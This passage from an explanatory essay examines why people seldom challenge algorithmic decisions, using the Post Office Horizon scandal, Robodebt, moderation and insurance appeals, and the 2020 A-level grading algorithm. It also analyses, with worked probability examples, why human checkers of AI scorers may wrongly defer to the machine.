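| Hiring, algorithm | 56.5% | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| Hiring, human staff | 56.7% | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Benefits, algorithm | 23.8% | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% |
| Benefits, human staff | 32.6% | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% |

People were more willing to act against an algorithm's decision than against one made by staff wherever the difference was statistically significant. This was true of class actions in both cases and of complaints in the benefits case. Treyger and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that algorithms discourage people from seeking redress.

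If anything, the table understates how much the algorithm mattered, because it leaves out everyone who thought the process was fair. Far more people objected to the algorithm in the first place. The share of all respondents who both thought the process unfair and were likely to complain is:

share who would object = share who thought it unfair × share of those likely to complain

For hiring, multiplying the two proportions gives about 32% for the algorithm (0.653 × 0.485) and about 11% for human staff (0.234 × 0.460). For benefits, the figures are about 61% and 33%. On this measure, using an algorithm roughly tripled the share of people who said they would complain in hiring and roughly doubled it in benefits.

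In the survey, respondents who thought the process was unfair but would not act could choose from a list of reasons, one of which was that it was hard to work out who was to blame. In the hiring case, 23.8% gave this reason when an algorithm decided and 29.5% when human staff did. In the benefits case, the figures were 14.7% and 27.3%. These groups were small, and Treyger and colleagues did not think the answers reliable enough to feature among their main results. But the answers do not suggest that the algorithm made it harder to work out who was to blame.

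This need not contradict Bigman and colleagues. Their participants reacted to discrimination, which people judge largely by motive. A claimant can ask an agency to correct a mistake without thinking that anyone meant harm, and the agency is the obvious place to complain whether its staff or its software made the error. Believing that no one is to blame may therefore deter complaints about prejudice more than complaints about errors.

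Survey answers are a weak guide to real appeal rates. Some of Treyger and colleagues' respondents said they were likely both to take no action and to take legal action. Saying you would complain takes no effort, whether a person or a machine made the decision, so the comparison between the two is more trustworthy than the percentages.

The largest differences in the table are between the two cases. Among those who thought the algorithm's process was unfair, 48.5% would complain about a missed job and 87.2% about refused benefits. For human staff, the figures are 46.0% and 79.8%. The cases differ in several ways, including how natural it is to appeal against each decision. Another difference is that the benefits claimant clearly met the requirements, while nobody could say for certain that the applicant should have got the job. Sam is more like the applicant, because no rule specifies what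 his rating should have been. He may be willing to challenge a machine's mistake but say nothing because he cannot tell whether it has made one.

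## The case that institutions, not psychology, keep people from objecting

Sam cannot tell whether the software made a mistake, partly because he sees only his score, a 2 out of 5. His employer holds the recordings, transcripts and scoring rules he would need to check it. The third view of machine scoring starts from this imbalance. It holds that people stay silent mainly because objecting is burdensome, somebody else has the evidence, and they must prove a score wrong before anyone will correct it.

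Suppose the rating costs Sam a £300 bonus, and preparing an appeal would take a day of unpaid leave worth £100. The appeal is worth making if:

chance of winning × £300 > £100

If Sam has to prove that the software misheard him, and his employer won't release the transcripts, his chance of winning an appeal might be 10%. The appeal is then worth £30 to him, and he should let it go. If his employer had to justify the rating instead, his chance might be 60% and the appeal would be worth £180, even though his opinion of himself and of the software would be the same.

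If institutions, not psychology, keep people from objecting, then experiments on blame and fairness study judgments that often have little effect on who complains. This view would be weaker if people who had the evidence they needed, an easy appeal and little to lose still kept quiet because they blamed themselves. Much of the evidence for it comes from public scandals, which show in detail what obstacles people faced but seldom show what people would have done without those obstacles.

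### False debts at the Post Office

Horizon is the accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It is ordinary accounting software, not AI. Sub-postmasters run branches under contract, often alongside a shop. Horizon recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have, which they compared with the cash they actually had:

shortfall = cash according to Horizon − cash counted

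If a bug recorded a customer's £1,000 payment twice, for example, the branch would appear to be £1,000 short although nobody had taken anything.

The Post Office turned Horizon's figures into judgments of people by treating the shortfalls as real, demanding the money from sub-postmasters and prosecuting many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Horizon itself did not rate anyone. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had not happened. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence, and the Post Office suspended thousands of sub-postmasters. The families of 13 people who took their own lives attribute the deaths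 to false shortfalls.

These findings come from the first volume of the Inquiry's report, which focuses on the harm to people and compensation. The evidence about who knew of the faults, and when, is still to come. Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (July 2026) that the other five volumes would appear together and were some months from completion.

Sub-postmasters began to complain almost as soon as Horizon arrived in their branches. Jacqueline McDonald made 256 calls to the helpline about transactions and balancing before auditors came. Geoffrey Pound called two or three times a week. Staff sometimes told him that the discrepancies would sort themselves out and sometimes told him to "make them good". The third view therefore has to distinguish between discouraging people from objecting and ignoring them when they do. The Post Office certainly ignored them. Its chair,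 Nigel Railton, admits in *We apologise unreservedly* that it "did not listen to postmasters".

### Paying for losses that never happened

Nobody knows exactly how many people covered false shortfalls with their own money. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry considers it almost impossible to establish how many people suffered, but it estimates that the compensation schemes have about 10,000 eligible claimants and expects that number to rise. Some of them lost tens or hundreds of pounds, and others lost their homes. The figure is only a rough guide to how many paid, since some claimants could not pay and some people who did may never have claimed.

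Relatives often provided the money. Martin Griffiths, who ran a branch in Ellesmere Port, repaid very large sums, including his parents' entire savings of about £62,000. Christopher Trousdale's parents remortgaged their home to lend him £15,000, of which about £7,800 went to the Post Office. Deirdre Connolly borrowed about £14,000 from her family and her husband's after an investigator accused her of giving stolen money to paramilitaries. She described paying as "like having money extorted from you with menace". Connolly clearly didn't think she owed the money, although the payments alone might look like admissions.

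Only about 555 people joined the lawsuit that eventually exposed Horizon's faults, roughly one for every 18 of today's eligible claimants. The Post Office expected just a few hundred claims when it opened its first compensation scheme in 2020. Cost and fear probably kept many people out of the lawsuit, but some may never have known they had anything to sue about. The Inquiry accepts that sub-postmasters and their staff sometimes caused shortfalls by genuine mistakes, so a person who was £200 short could reasonably conclude she had miscounted, pay the money and forget about it. In Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's terms, she never got as far as naming the injury. She would also be unlikely to give evidence to an inquiry, which makes this kind of self-blame very hard to count.

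The later appeals provide better evidence. Courts began to quash Horizon convictions in December 2020, and most of the appeals that followed either succeeded or strongly suggested that others would. Even so, only a small proportion of the people convicted appealed, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute instead. By then the faults in Horizon were public knowledge, so most of those who hadn't appealed probably no longer thought they had caused the shortfalls. They may have distrusted the courts, wanted to leave the matter alone or not known how to begin.

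### Told that nobody else had the problem

Many sub-postmasters complained that the helpline made them feel they were the only ones with balancing problems. The psychologist Harold Kelley argued in 1967 that people use this kind of comparison to decide what caused a problem. They infer that the system is probably at fault if everyone has trouble with it, and that the person probably is if nobody else does. Telling callers that they were alone gave them false evidence against themselves and a reason to think that nobody would believe them.

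Institutional and psychological explanations are hard to separate here, because the Post Office could have kept people quiet by convincing them that they were the only ones with shortfalls. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry shows more clearly that people were told this than that they believed it. Maureen McKelvey, who ran a branch in Northern Ireland and had shortfalls most weeks, was told it but "didn't believe them for one minute". Trousdale expected the auditors to find a shortfall and hoped that they would correct what he called system errors. Griffiths, by contrast, became so depressed that he didn't respond when his sister told him that others had the same problem. His family says that he had been made to feel he was the only one, though depression can make a person withdraw whatever he thinks caused his troubles.

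The witnesses mostly describe shame, isolation and fear. Connolly said that the shame of taking her family's money "still burns", though she compared the payment to extortion. A court convicted Tracy Felstead after a shortfall at the counter where she worked at 19. She later made sure that someone else was present whenever she cashed up a till. She may have doubted herself, or wanted a witness in case she was falsely accused again. As in Wenzel and colleagues' voice-assistant experiment, such reactions do not show what a person thinks caused the problem.

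The Inquiry describes cases in which sub-postmasters suspected that their own employees, or even relatives who helped in the branch, had taken the money. This blames someone else, but it keeps suspicion off the software just as well as self-blame does. Anyone who asks sub-postmasters only whether they blamed themselves or the machine will miss it.

Most of these accounts date from about 2022, after the High Court had ruled against the Post Office and other courts had begun to quash convictions. A person who doubted herself in 2003 may remember this differently once she knows she was right. Williams also chose 17 cases, mostly to show severe suffering, and the Post Office did not challenge the witnesses' evidence. These choices make sense for an inquiry into harm, but they rule out any estimate of how common self-blame was. People rather than software carried out the audits, made the accusations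 and brought the prosecutions. There is also no comparison with cases in which an auditor found the same shortfalls by hand, so nobody can say whether sub-postmasters would have doubted themselves more or less.

### Guilty pleas

Defendants in the Horizon cases often pleaded guilty because of a lawyer's advice about sentencing, so a guilty plea did not necessarily mean that they blamed themselves. A conviction for theft from a post office usually meant prison, while someone who admitted false accounting could hope for a suspended or community sentence. The table gives eight of the cases that the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry describes. Courts later quashed all eight people's convictions.

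| Defendant | Alleged loss | Response to the charges | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harjinder Butoy | about £206,000 | denied them | 39 months in prison |
| Jacqueline McDonald | over £93,000 | pleaded guilty on advice | 18 months in prison |
| Janine Powell | about £74,000 | denied them | 18 months in prison |
| Sami Sabet | about £50,600 | pleaded guilty on advice | suspended sentence and unpaid work |
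| Kamran Ashraf | about £25,000 | pleaded guilty after advice | 9 months in prison |
| Damian Owen | about £25,000 | denied them | 8 months in prison |
| Christopher Trousdale | £7,846 | pleaded guilty on advice | community and probation orders |
| Robert Thomson | about £7,000 | pleaded guilty on advice | unpaid work |

Ashraf's case shows that a guilty plea can be poor evidence of what a defendant believes. A solicitor advised him and his wife, Siema Kamran, that one of them should plead guilty and could expect no more than "a slap on the wrist". Kamran was pregnant, so Ashraf insisted on taking the blame. Although Powell had children at home, she turned down a similar bargain because she could not accept that she had done anything wrong.

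Pleading guilty did not always bring a shorter sentence. Ashraf, who pleaded guilty, got a longer sentence than Owen, who went to trial over about the same sum. Eight cases chosen for other reasons cannot show how pleas affected sentences on average, and sentences depend on much besides the plea. Each guilty plea also meant that no jury would examine Horizon's data in that case, and it gave the Post Office another conviction that seemed to confirm the figures.

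Fighting a civil claim could be ruinous. Lee Castleton disputed his shortfall in the High Court and lost in 2007. The judge ordered him to pay £25,858.95, and he was also liable for £270,995.78 in Post Office legal costs. Castleton has since said that he will sue the Post Office and Fujitsu, alleging that the judgment was obtained by fraud. A sub-postmaster who heard about his case at the time would have had good reason to pay, even if completely sure that Horizon was wrong.

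### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A defendant can rebut this presumption, but is unlikely to get the necessary evidence without access to the system, according to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*. Someone accused because of a faulty program therefore needs its error logs to cast doubt on it, but the accuser or the accuser's supplier has them.

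It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the evidence went before the courts with a presumption that nobody could question it. Both could be right, since lawyers need not cite a rule that everyone takes for granted. But a different rule would have helped people who pleaded guilty before any court tested the data only if it had made their lawyers more confident of winning.

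Reform has been slow. In the same month, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Under her amendment, courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, said that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still function. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

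The main argument against abolition is that prosecutors could face long delays if they had to prove that every phone and till worked. Almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, according to a remark that Baroness Kidron quotes in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Kidron replies that the more courts depend on such evidence, the more it matters that people can test it. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, shares the concern about delays and other practical problems. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring such proof in every case. They approved narrower draft changes and sent them for consultation with the peers who had taken part in the debate.

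The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, dates from 29 June and does not change the hearsay rules, which the draft concerned. The draft would not remove the presumption either. Arbuthnot called it an absurdity that the law would go on treating computer evidence as reliable. Parallel Parliament records that Kidron asked how anyone could contest an error "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged".

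Beamish also told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program some branches used before Horizon. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. The Post Office is contesting the case even though the government has agreed to compensate people harmed by Capture.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt, an Australian programme that claimed back welfare payments, depended even more on the burden of proof. At its peak it sent 20,000 debt notices a week, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Beyond Robodebt* (2023). It used no AI either. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the benefits paid by Centrelink, the welfare agency.

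An invented example with simplified benefit rules shows what went wrong. Suppose an unemployed person gets $500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. Priya works for the first half of the year and earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, which is $26,000. She then loses her job and correctly claims $500 a fortnight for the other 13. She owes nothing. Averaging gives a different answer:

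average income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

benefit due = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight

supposed debt = 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850

The calculation counts Priya as earning $1,000 a fortnight while she was out of work. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have casual jobs or move in and out of work. The method was therefore least reliable for many of the people it was used on.

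The tax records and the arithmetic were correct, but the calculation relied on a mistaken assumption that the recipient might not know about. This made it hard to see why the figure was wrong. Priya would have to work out that somebody had averaged her income before she could explain why that mattered. If the notice concerned a year long past, she might not remember what she had earned each fortnight. She could easily suspect that she had filled in a form wrongly.

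She would then have had to disprove the debt. Victoria Legal Aid's clients had to find old payslips and bank statements. One of them, Brett, no longer received benefits and had to set up his government account again, prove his identity and upload many documents before he could argue his case. Other clients could not get basic information about how Centrelink had calculated their debts, and some never received notice of them. Centrelink did not always suspend a debt while reviewing it. In a 2019 survey, 78% of clients said they had trouble dealing with Centrelink about their robodebt. People who seek legal help probably had more trouble than average, so the figure for all recipients may be lower.

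Some people gave up even with a lawyer's help. Rowan McRae, a director at Victoria Legal Aid, told the royal commission on the scheme that "people were paying the government money they didn't in fact owe". Others paid under pressure. A private debt collector pushed Madeleine Masterton, who later challenged the scheme in court, to pay the whole sum. Another client, whom the organisation calls Isabella, was homeless when Centrelink began deducting money from her payments, which left her without enough for food.

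Isabella said that she had been "treated like a criminal" and could not fight back. She blamed the government, so her case supports the third view. But she and the others had all received help from a legal service and agreed to tell their stories. Someone who believed the notice and paid would have had no reason to call a lawyer, just as a sub-postmaster who thought she had miscounted had no reason to join a lawsuit. The clients' stories show that people can give in without blaming themselves, but they don't show how many recipients believed the notices, or whether recipients would have found the same demand easier to dispute if a Centrelink officer had worked it out.

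The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) found the scheme unfair and unlawful, and its recommendations address both feelings and procedures. It tells the agency to avoid "language and conduct which reinforces feelings of stigma and shame". It also calls for a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, and tells staff not to pursue a debt while somebody is disputing it unless the law expressly allows this. Under that last rule, Isabella could have objected without losing money for food in the meantime.

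Litigation ended Robodebt. Masterton and Deanna Amato, both clients of Victoria Legal Aid, brought cases that established that debts raised by averaging were unlawful, which achieved more than a great many individual complaints. Another client, whose debt was wiped after the Federal Court case, thought that dealing with it alone would have driven her mad.

### Who appeals

West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, studied a more ordinary situation than a scandal, surveying 519 social media users whose posts or accounts a platform had removed or restricted. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that 230 of them appealed and 245 did not. Among those who did not appeal, some didn't know how and others expected no reply. That expectation was realistic, because people who did appeal complained that instructions were missing, that they got no answer and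 that they never reached a human.

These reasons fit the third view well, but people may prefer to tell a researcher that an appeal was pointless than that they deserved the penalty. Another survey offers a rough check. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, questioned 907 users of the discussion site Reddit a few hours after the removal of a post, and 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Suppose the same share of West's respondents felt that way and none of them appealed:

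people who accepted the removal = 0.18 × 475 ≈ 86

silent for some other reason = 245 − 86 = 159, or 65%

On these assumptions, about two thirds of the people who did not appeal had some reason other than thinking the platform was right. The surveys covered different sites and different people, and users who didn't call a removal appropriate may have been unsure. The true share could be well above or below two thirds, but acceptance would be the main reason for silence only in a very different group of users. People can also accept a removal without blaming themselves. Neither survey separates removals by software from removals by human moderators.

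The numbers are much larger in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, and they often require approval before a patient can have a treatment. KFF, a health policy organization, reported that these insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the refusals, but 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. So fewer than one refusal in ten was at least partly overturned (0.117 × 0.817 ≈ 0.096).

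Patients and doctors probably appeal when they have the strongest case, so we can't assume that four fifths of the other refusals were mistakes too. KFF's figures also don't separate out automated refusals, so they can't show whether people object less to a machine. But self-blame can hardly explain why close to nine in ten refusals went unchallenged, because an insurer that refuses to pay for a scan isn't judging how well the patient did anything. Some patients may have thought the insurer was right about their treatment, and others may have been too ill to argue or paid for it themselves.

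A case from Houston is closer to Sam's situation because it involves software that rated people's work. The city's school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to judge teachers by their students' progress, and dismissed some teachers based on their scores. The company that designed the system treated its code and method as trade secrets. Lyons and colleagues describe how twelve teachers and their union went to court and argued successfully that they could not meaningfully challenge their dismissals without more information.

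These teachers based their objection on the withheld evidence, so they didn't have to prove any particular score wrong. But they had a union to share the cost of a lawsuit. Sub-postmasters did not form their own organisation, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, until 2009, a decade after Horizon's launch, and were not ready to sue until about 2016.

### The summer of the A-level algorithm

In England in August 2020, hundreds of thousands of teenagers found out at the same moment that software had graded them, and the government backed down within a week. Ministers had cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams on which most university places depend, because of the pandemic. Teachers instead estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to combine these rankings with each school's past results. The algorithm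 lowered almost 40% of the teachers' grades. A very able student at a school with a poor record could lose a university place because earlier students there had done badly.

Results came out on 13 August, and students soon protested in the streets against the algorithm. On 17 August the government announced that students could have their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

Formal appeals played little part. Students could not appeal directly and had to rely on their schools, and Ofqual published guidance on one kind of appeal and withdrew it within hours. Students protested instead, which a narrow version of the third view, counting only official routes, would not predict. Protesting took little effort from each student and had a good chance of success because so many others had the same complaint in the same week. They could tell that something had gone wrong without seeing the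 program's code, because the pattern was visible in their classmates' results and in the newspapers.

Unlike almost everyone in the other cases, the students also had a human judgment to compare with the machine's. But this comparison isn't a fair test of whether people object more to machines, because the teachers' grades were usually the same or higher, which gave students an obvious reason to prefer them. If teachers had lowered the algorithm's grades, there might have been protests against teachers.

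The protests also don't show that institutions matter rather than self-blame. The students had not sat the exams, so they had no performance to blame themselves for. They also learned at once that thousands of others were in the same position, while helpline staff told sub-postmasters that they were alone. Knowing that others are affected makes people less likely to blame themselves and improves their chances if they object. Suppose Sam and his colleagues compared their ratings and found that everyone with his accent had got a 2. He would have less reason to think he was bad at his job. He would also have evidence to show his employer, and people to complain with. If he then appealed, the appeal alone would not show whether self-doubt or poor odds had been holding him back.

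## Why someone checking an AI may take its error for their own

Suppose Sam's employer asks a colleague, Nadia, to check the software's scoring. She listens to one of his calls and thinks he handled it well, but the software gave it a fail. She can flag the mark as possibly wrong, or she can decide she must have missed something and leave the mark alone.

If people who receive machine scores sometimes take them as evidence about themselves, an overseer like Nadia might also take a disagreement with the machine as evidence of her own mistake. She might then stop flagging the machine's errors, which could do more harm than one unfair rating because those errors can affect everyone the software scores.

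But Nadia should find it easier than Sam to object. The mark is not about her, so she can reject it without seeming to make excuses, and her job is to disagree when the software is wrong. She also has the recording, which Sam lacks, and she can flag a mark without taking unpaid leave to write an appeal. However, the self-serving bias gives Sam a motive to find fault with a low mark, and Nadia has no such motive when the mark is someone else's.

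Their positions become more alike if the employer scores Nadia too. If her score depends on how often she agrees with the software, or with reference answers prepared in advance, every disagreement could count against her.

### How often the overseer is the one who is wrong

Self-doubt is often reasonable for someone in Nadia's position. Suppose each call either passes or fails, the software is right about 95% of calls and Nadia is right about 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a call that misleads the software is no more likely than any other to mislead her. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong:

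software wrong, Nadia right = 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

software right, Nadia wrong = 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

disagreements = 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23

Nadia and the software disagree on 23% of calls, and the software is wrong in about 17% of those (0.04 ÷ 0.23). So when its mark differs from hers, she is usually right to doubt herself.

Yet those disagreements contain most of the software's errors. In 1,000 calls the software makes 50 errors, and Nadia disagrees with 40 of them. She makes the same mistake on the other 10, so nobody notices. If she learns from experience that she is usually the one who is wrong and stops flagging disagreements, all 50 errors get through.

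| Software's accuracy | Calls on which they disagree | Disagreements in which the software is wrong | Software's errors that Nadia disagrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 80% |
| 95% | 23% | 17% | 80% |
| 99% | 21% | 4% | 80% |

An overseer therefore has more reason to doubt herself when the system is more accurate. If the system were 99% accurate, Nadia would be right in only about one in 26 of her disagreements with it, although she would still disagree with four fifths of its errors.

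Nadia's 80% is an average, and she is probably surer of some calls than others. Suppose she is right about 99% of the clearest calls, such as those where the customer thanks Sam for solving the problem. If the software is still right about 95% of these calls, it is wrong in 84% of the cases where they disagree. If Nadia can tell the clear calls from the unclear ones, she would do well to trust her judgment on the clear ones and doubt her hunches on the rest.

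Nadia's errors are probably not independent of the software's, since a poor recording can mislead both. If she is right about only half of the calls that the software gets wrong, but still about 80% of calls overall, the software is wrong in 12.5% of their disagreements. She would also agree with the other half of its errors.

People often disagree with AI scorers. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people rated 300 transcripts that an AI scorer had also assessed for behaviour such as persuasion and coercion. Their yes-or-no answers differed from the scorer's 25% of the time. We can't tell from that figure alone who was wrong. Two judges who make independent errors and are each right about 85% of the time would also disagree on about 25% of cases, and each would be wrong in half of those.

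The researchers read 48 of the disputed findings to see what had gone wrong. Some of the disputes seem to have been about the meaning of a word. For example, the scorer applied the label "manipulation" to an agent that had reframed a finding. The calculation doesn't apply to such cases, because it assumes that one answer is right.

### Physicists who should have doubted themselves

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, grading them against solutions by the specialists who supplied the problems. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in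 every such case, and its final score with web search was 49 out of 50.

An expert who saw that Astra had a different answer would therefore have had good reason to recheck her own. The same deference to a weaker model would have been a mistake. GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the problems under the same conditions, and it used five-dimensional formulas on a four-dimensional problem. Even Astra wrongly labeled two problems impossible when it had no web access.

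The disagreements were useful because they led people to check the calculations again. Nadia can listen to a call again, but she cannot prove that Sam was helpful the way a physicist can prove a result. This kind of check also misses shared mistakes, because if an expert and Astra had made the same error, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again.

### When a flag is worth raising

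An overseer who is probably wrong may still have good reason to flag, because missing an error can cost far more than an unnecessary check. She should flag when:

chance that the system is wrong × benefit of catching the error > cost of flagging

Suppose that correcting a wrong mark is worth £60 and a second person's check costs £5. At 95% accuracy, a flag is worth about £10 on average (0.17 × £60), so Nadia should raise it. At 99% it is worth about £2.30, so she should let the mark stand unless she is surer than usual. For a flag to be worthwhile, correcting a wrong mark has to be worth about six times the cost of the check at 95% accuracy and about 26 times at 99%.

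Excessive self-doubt leads a checker to underestimate the first term. If Nadia believes the software is wrong in only 5% of their disagreements, she will value a flag at £3 and keep quiet, even though its true value is £10.

Nadia may also keep quiet even if she judges her chances accurately, because Sam gains most from a corrected mark while she suffers the embarrassment of a false alarm. At 95% accuracy, about 83% of her flags would be false alarms. If she would pay £15 to avoid each one, that adds about £12 to the average cost of a flag, bringing the total above what the flag is worth. Her employer would see the same silence whether she misjudged her chances or wanted to avoid embarrassment. Encouraging her to trust her own judgment could help in the first case, but in the second her employer would have to make false alarms less embarrassing for her.

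### Grading people by whether they agree

Data labellers classify text and images or rate the output of AI systems, and developers use their answers to train and test AI. Many employers judge labellers' work partly by whether their answers match other people's.

*SherLIiC* (2019), a test of whether software can tell that one statement follows from another, includes a simple version:

trust = answers that match the majority's ÷ all the worker's answers

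The researchers excluded workers whose trust score was below 0.8 and collected new answers to replace theirs. Five workers answered each item. They all agreed on 53% of the items and split three to two on 19.6%. The average worker would therefore have differed from the majority on about 13% of answers, not far below the 20% limit. Most people with low scores were probably careless, but a careful worker who often noticed what the others had missed would also have scored low.

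Organisations check labellers' answers in several ways. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI's researchers occasionally checked how often labellers agreed, and generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labellers each to compare the labellers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four examples on which earlier raters had agreed strongly as test questions for new raters. The labelling company Labelbox compares its labellers' answers with a "ground truth". When no such answer exists, its *Inside the data factory* recommends choosing one by consensus and having trusted people verify it.

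Some researchers have tried to avoid penalizing reasonable disagreement. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) argues that test questions need answers that are certain enough, because it is hard to define what a careful worker should say on a controversial question. For *Play Favorites* (2025), experts rated a sample of items three times. Any rating between the lowest and the highest counted as accurate, so a labeller could differ from one expert without being counted wrong.

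These papers describe how researchers and companies grade labellers, but not whether the grading makes labellers doubt themselves. Some evidence of pressure to conform comes from an article by the journalist Varsha Bansal, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reprints in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate the output of Google's AI. When two raters gave the same response different ratings, they met to reach a consensus. One rater said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told Bansal that people with more motivation or cultural capital may sway such decisions.

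A person who gives in to a colleague may not have changed her mind. But their recorded ratings will match, so anyone who studies the ratings later won't see that she objected.

All these labellers had to agree with other people or with a reference answer. Measuring an overseer's agreement with the AI under review would be worse, because each error she correctly flagged would lower her score. Nadia matches the software on 77% of calls in the main example, which would put her below the cut-off in *SherLIiC*. An overseer who never made a mistake would match it on 95%, and one who copied every mark without listening would match it on 100%.

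Tennis umpires have worked under a standard of this kind. Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system, can show that an umpire's call was wrong and overrule it in front of the crowd. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) found that umpires at top tournaments made fewer mistakes overall once players could ask for a Hawk-Eye review. It also found that umpires began to call more balls in, with fewer wrong "out" calls but more wrong "in" calls. On close serves they made more mistakes than before, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024).

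The researchers attribute these changes to how bad umpires feel when a machine overrules their calls. This is evidence from real matches that experts decide differently when a machine may correct them. It doesn't show that umpires stopped trusting their eyes, since they may have been avoiding whichever mistake was more embarrassing. An umpire also makes the call before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, whereas Nadia may already know the software's mark when she forms her own view.

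### Taking responsibility for a shared error

An overseer may feel responsible for a system's error even when she knows the system made it. In the first of Nyilasy and colleagues' four vignette studies, loan assessors took more of the blame for a shared mistake when their partner was an AI than when it was another employee. The table compares that result with those of the three later studies, which used similar stories. A share of 100 would mean that the person bore all the responsibility and the partner none.

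| Study | Whose share participants rated | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | their own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | their own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | their own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
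| 4 | another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

In every comparison, people gave the human 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. (The paper's summary table prints 65.6 for serious harm in Study 2, which would make the largest difference 14 points, but 64.6 fits the reported test results.) The seriousness of the harm made little difference.

When their partner was an AI, participants took slightly less than half of the blame in Study 1 and more than half in Studies 3 and 4. With a human partner they always took less than half, as the self-serving bias would predict. Answers also varied more when the partner was an AI, with a standard deviation of 33 points in Study 1, compared with 24 for a human partner. Some people evidently put most of the blame on the AI, while others put most of it on themselves.

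Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, that is, publicly commit to their predictions and analyses in advance. The Study 1 result is also fairly close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.036). The later studies found larger differences with much stronger statistical evidence, so the effect is probably real in stories like these, which were all about bank loans.

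In Study 2, the human's share rose by 12.2 points on average, and the belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person accounted for 5.3 of those points. Threatened self-worth did not explain the effect in Study 3, nor did beliefs about whether the partner had a mind in Study 4.

These results concern people who have already found a mistake, whereas Nadia doesn't yet know whether there is one. Feeling responsible also doesn't mean believing that the machine was right, since an overseer who thinks "I should have caught that" has recognized the system's error. She might flag errors more readily next time, or she might hide this one because reporting it would expose her own lapse. Nyilasy and colleagues did not measure willingness to report errors.

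Something similar happened at Wimbledon in 2025, after the tournament replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye. Someone switched the system off by mistake for three points, and it failed to call a ball that had clearly landed out. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said the chair umpire was at fault, along with two officials who should have told him the system was down (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). Yet *You still cannot be serious!* (City St George's) notes that the tournament did not seem to give anyone a formal way to override the system during a match. An umpire who heard no call could easily have taken the silence to mean the ball was in.

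### Students who blamed ChatGPT

The blame went in the other direction in Ren's (2026) *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*. In this experiment, 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university answered 24 multiple-choice questions about logic, data and the credibility of claims. One group worked alone. Another consulted ChatGPT after choosing a first answer, and could then change it. The third also consulted ChatGPT, but before giving a final answer they had to answer three short questions designed to make them reflect, for instance on what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation.

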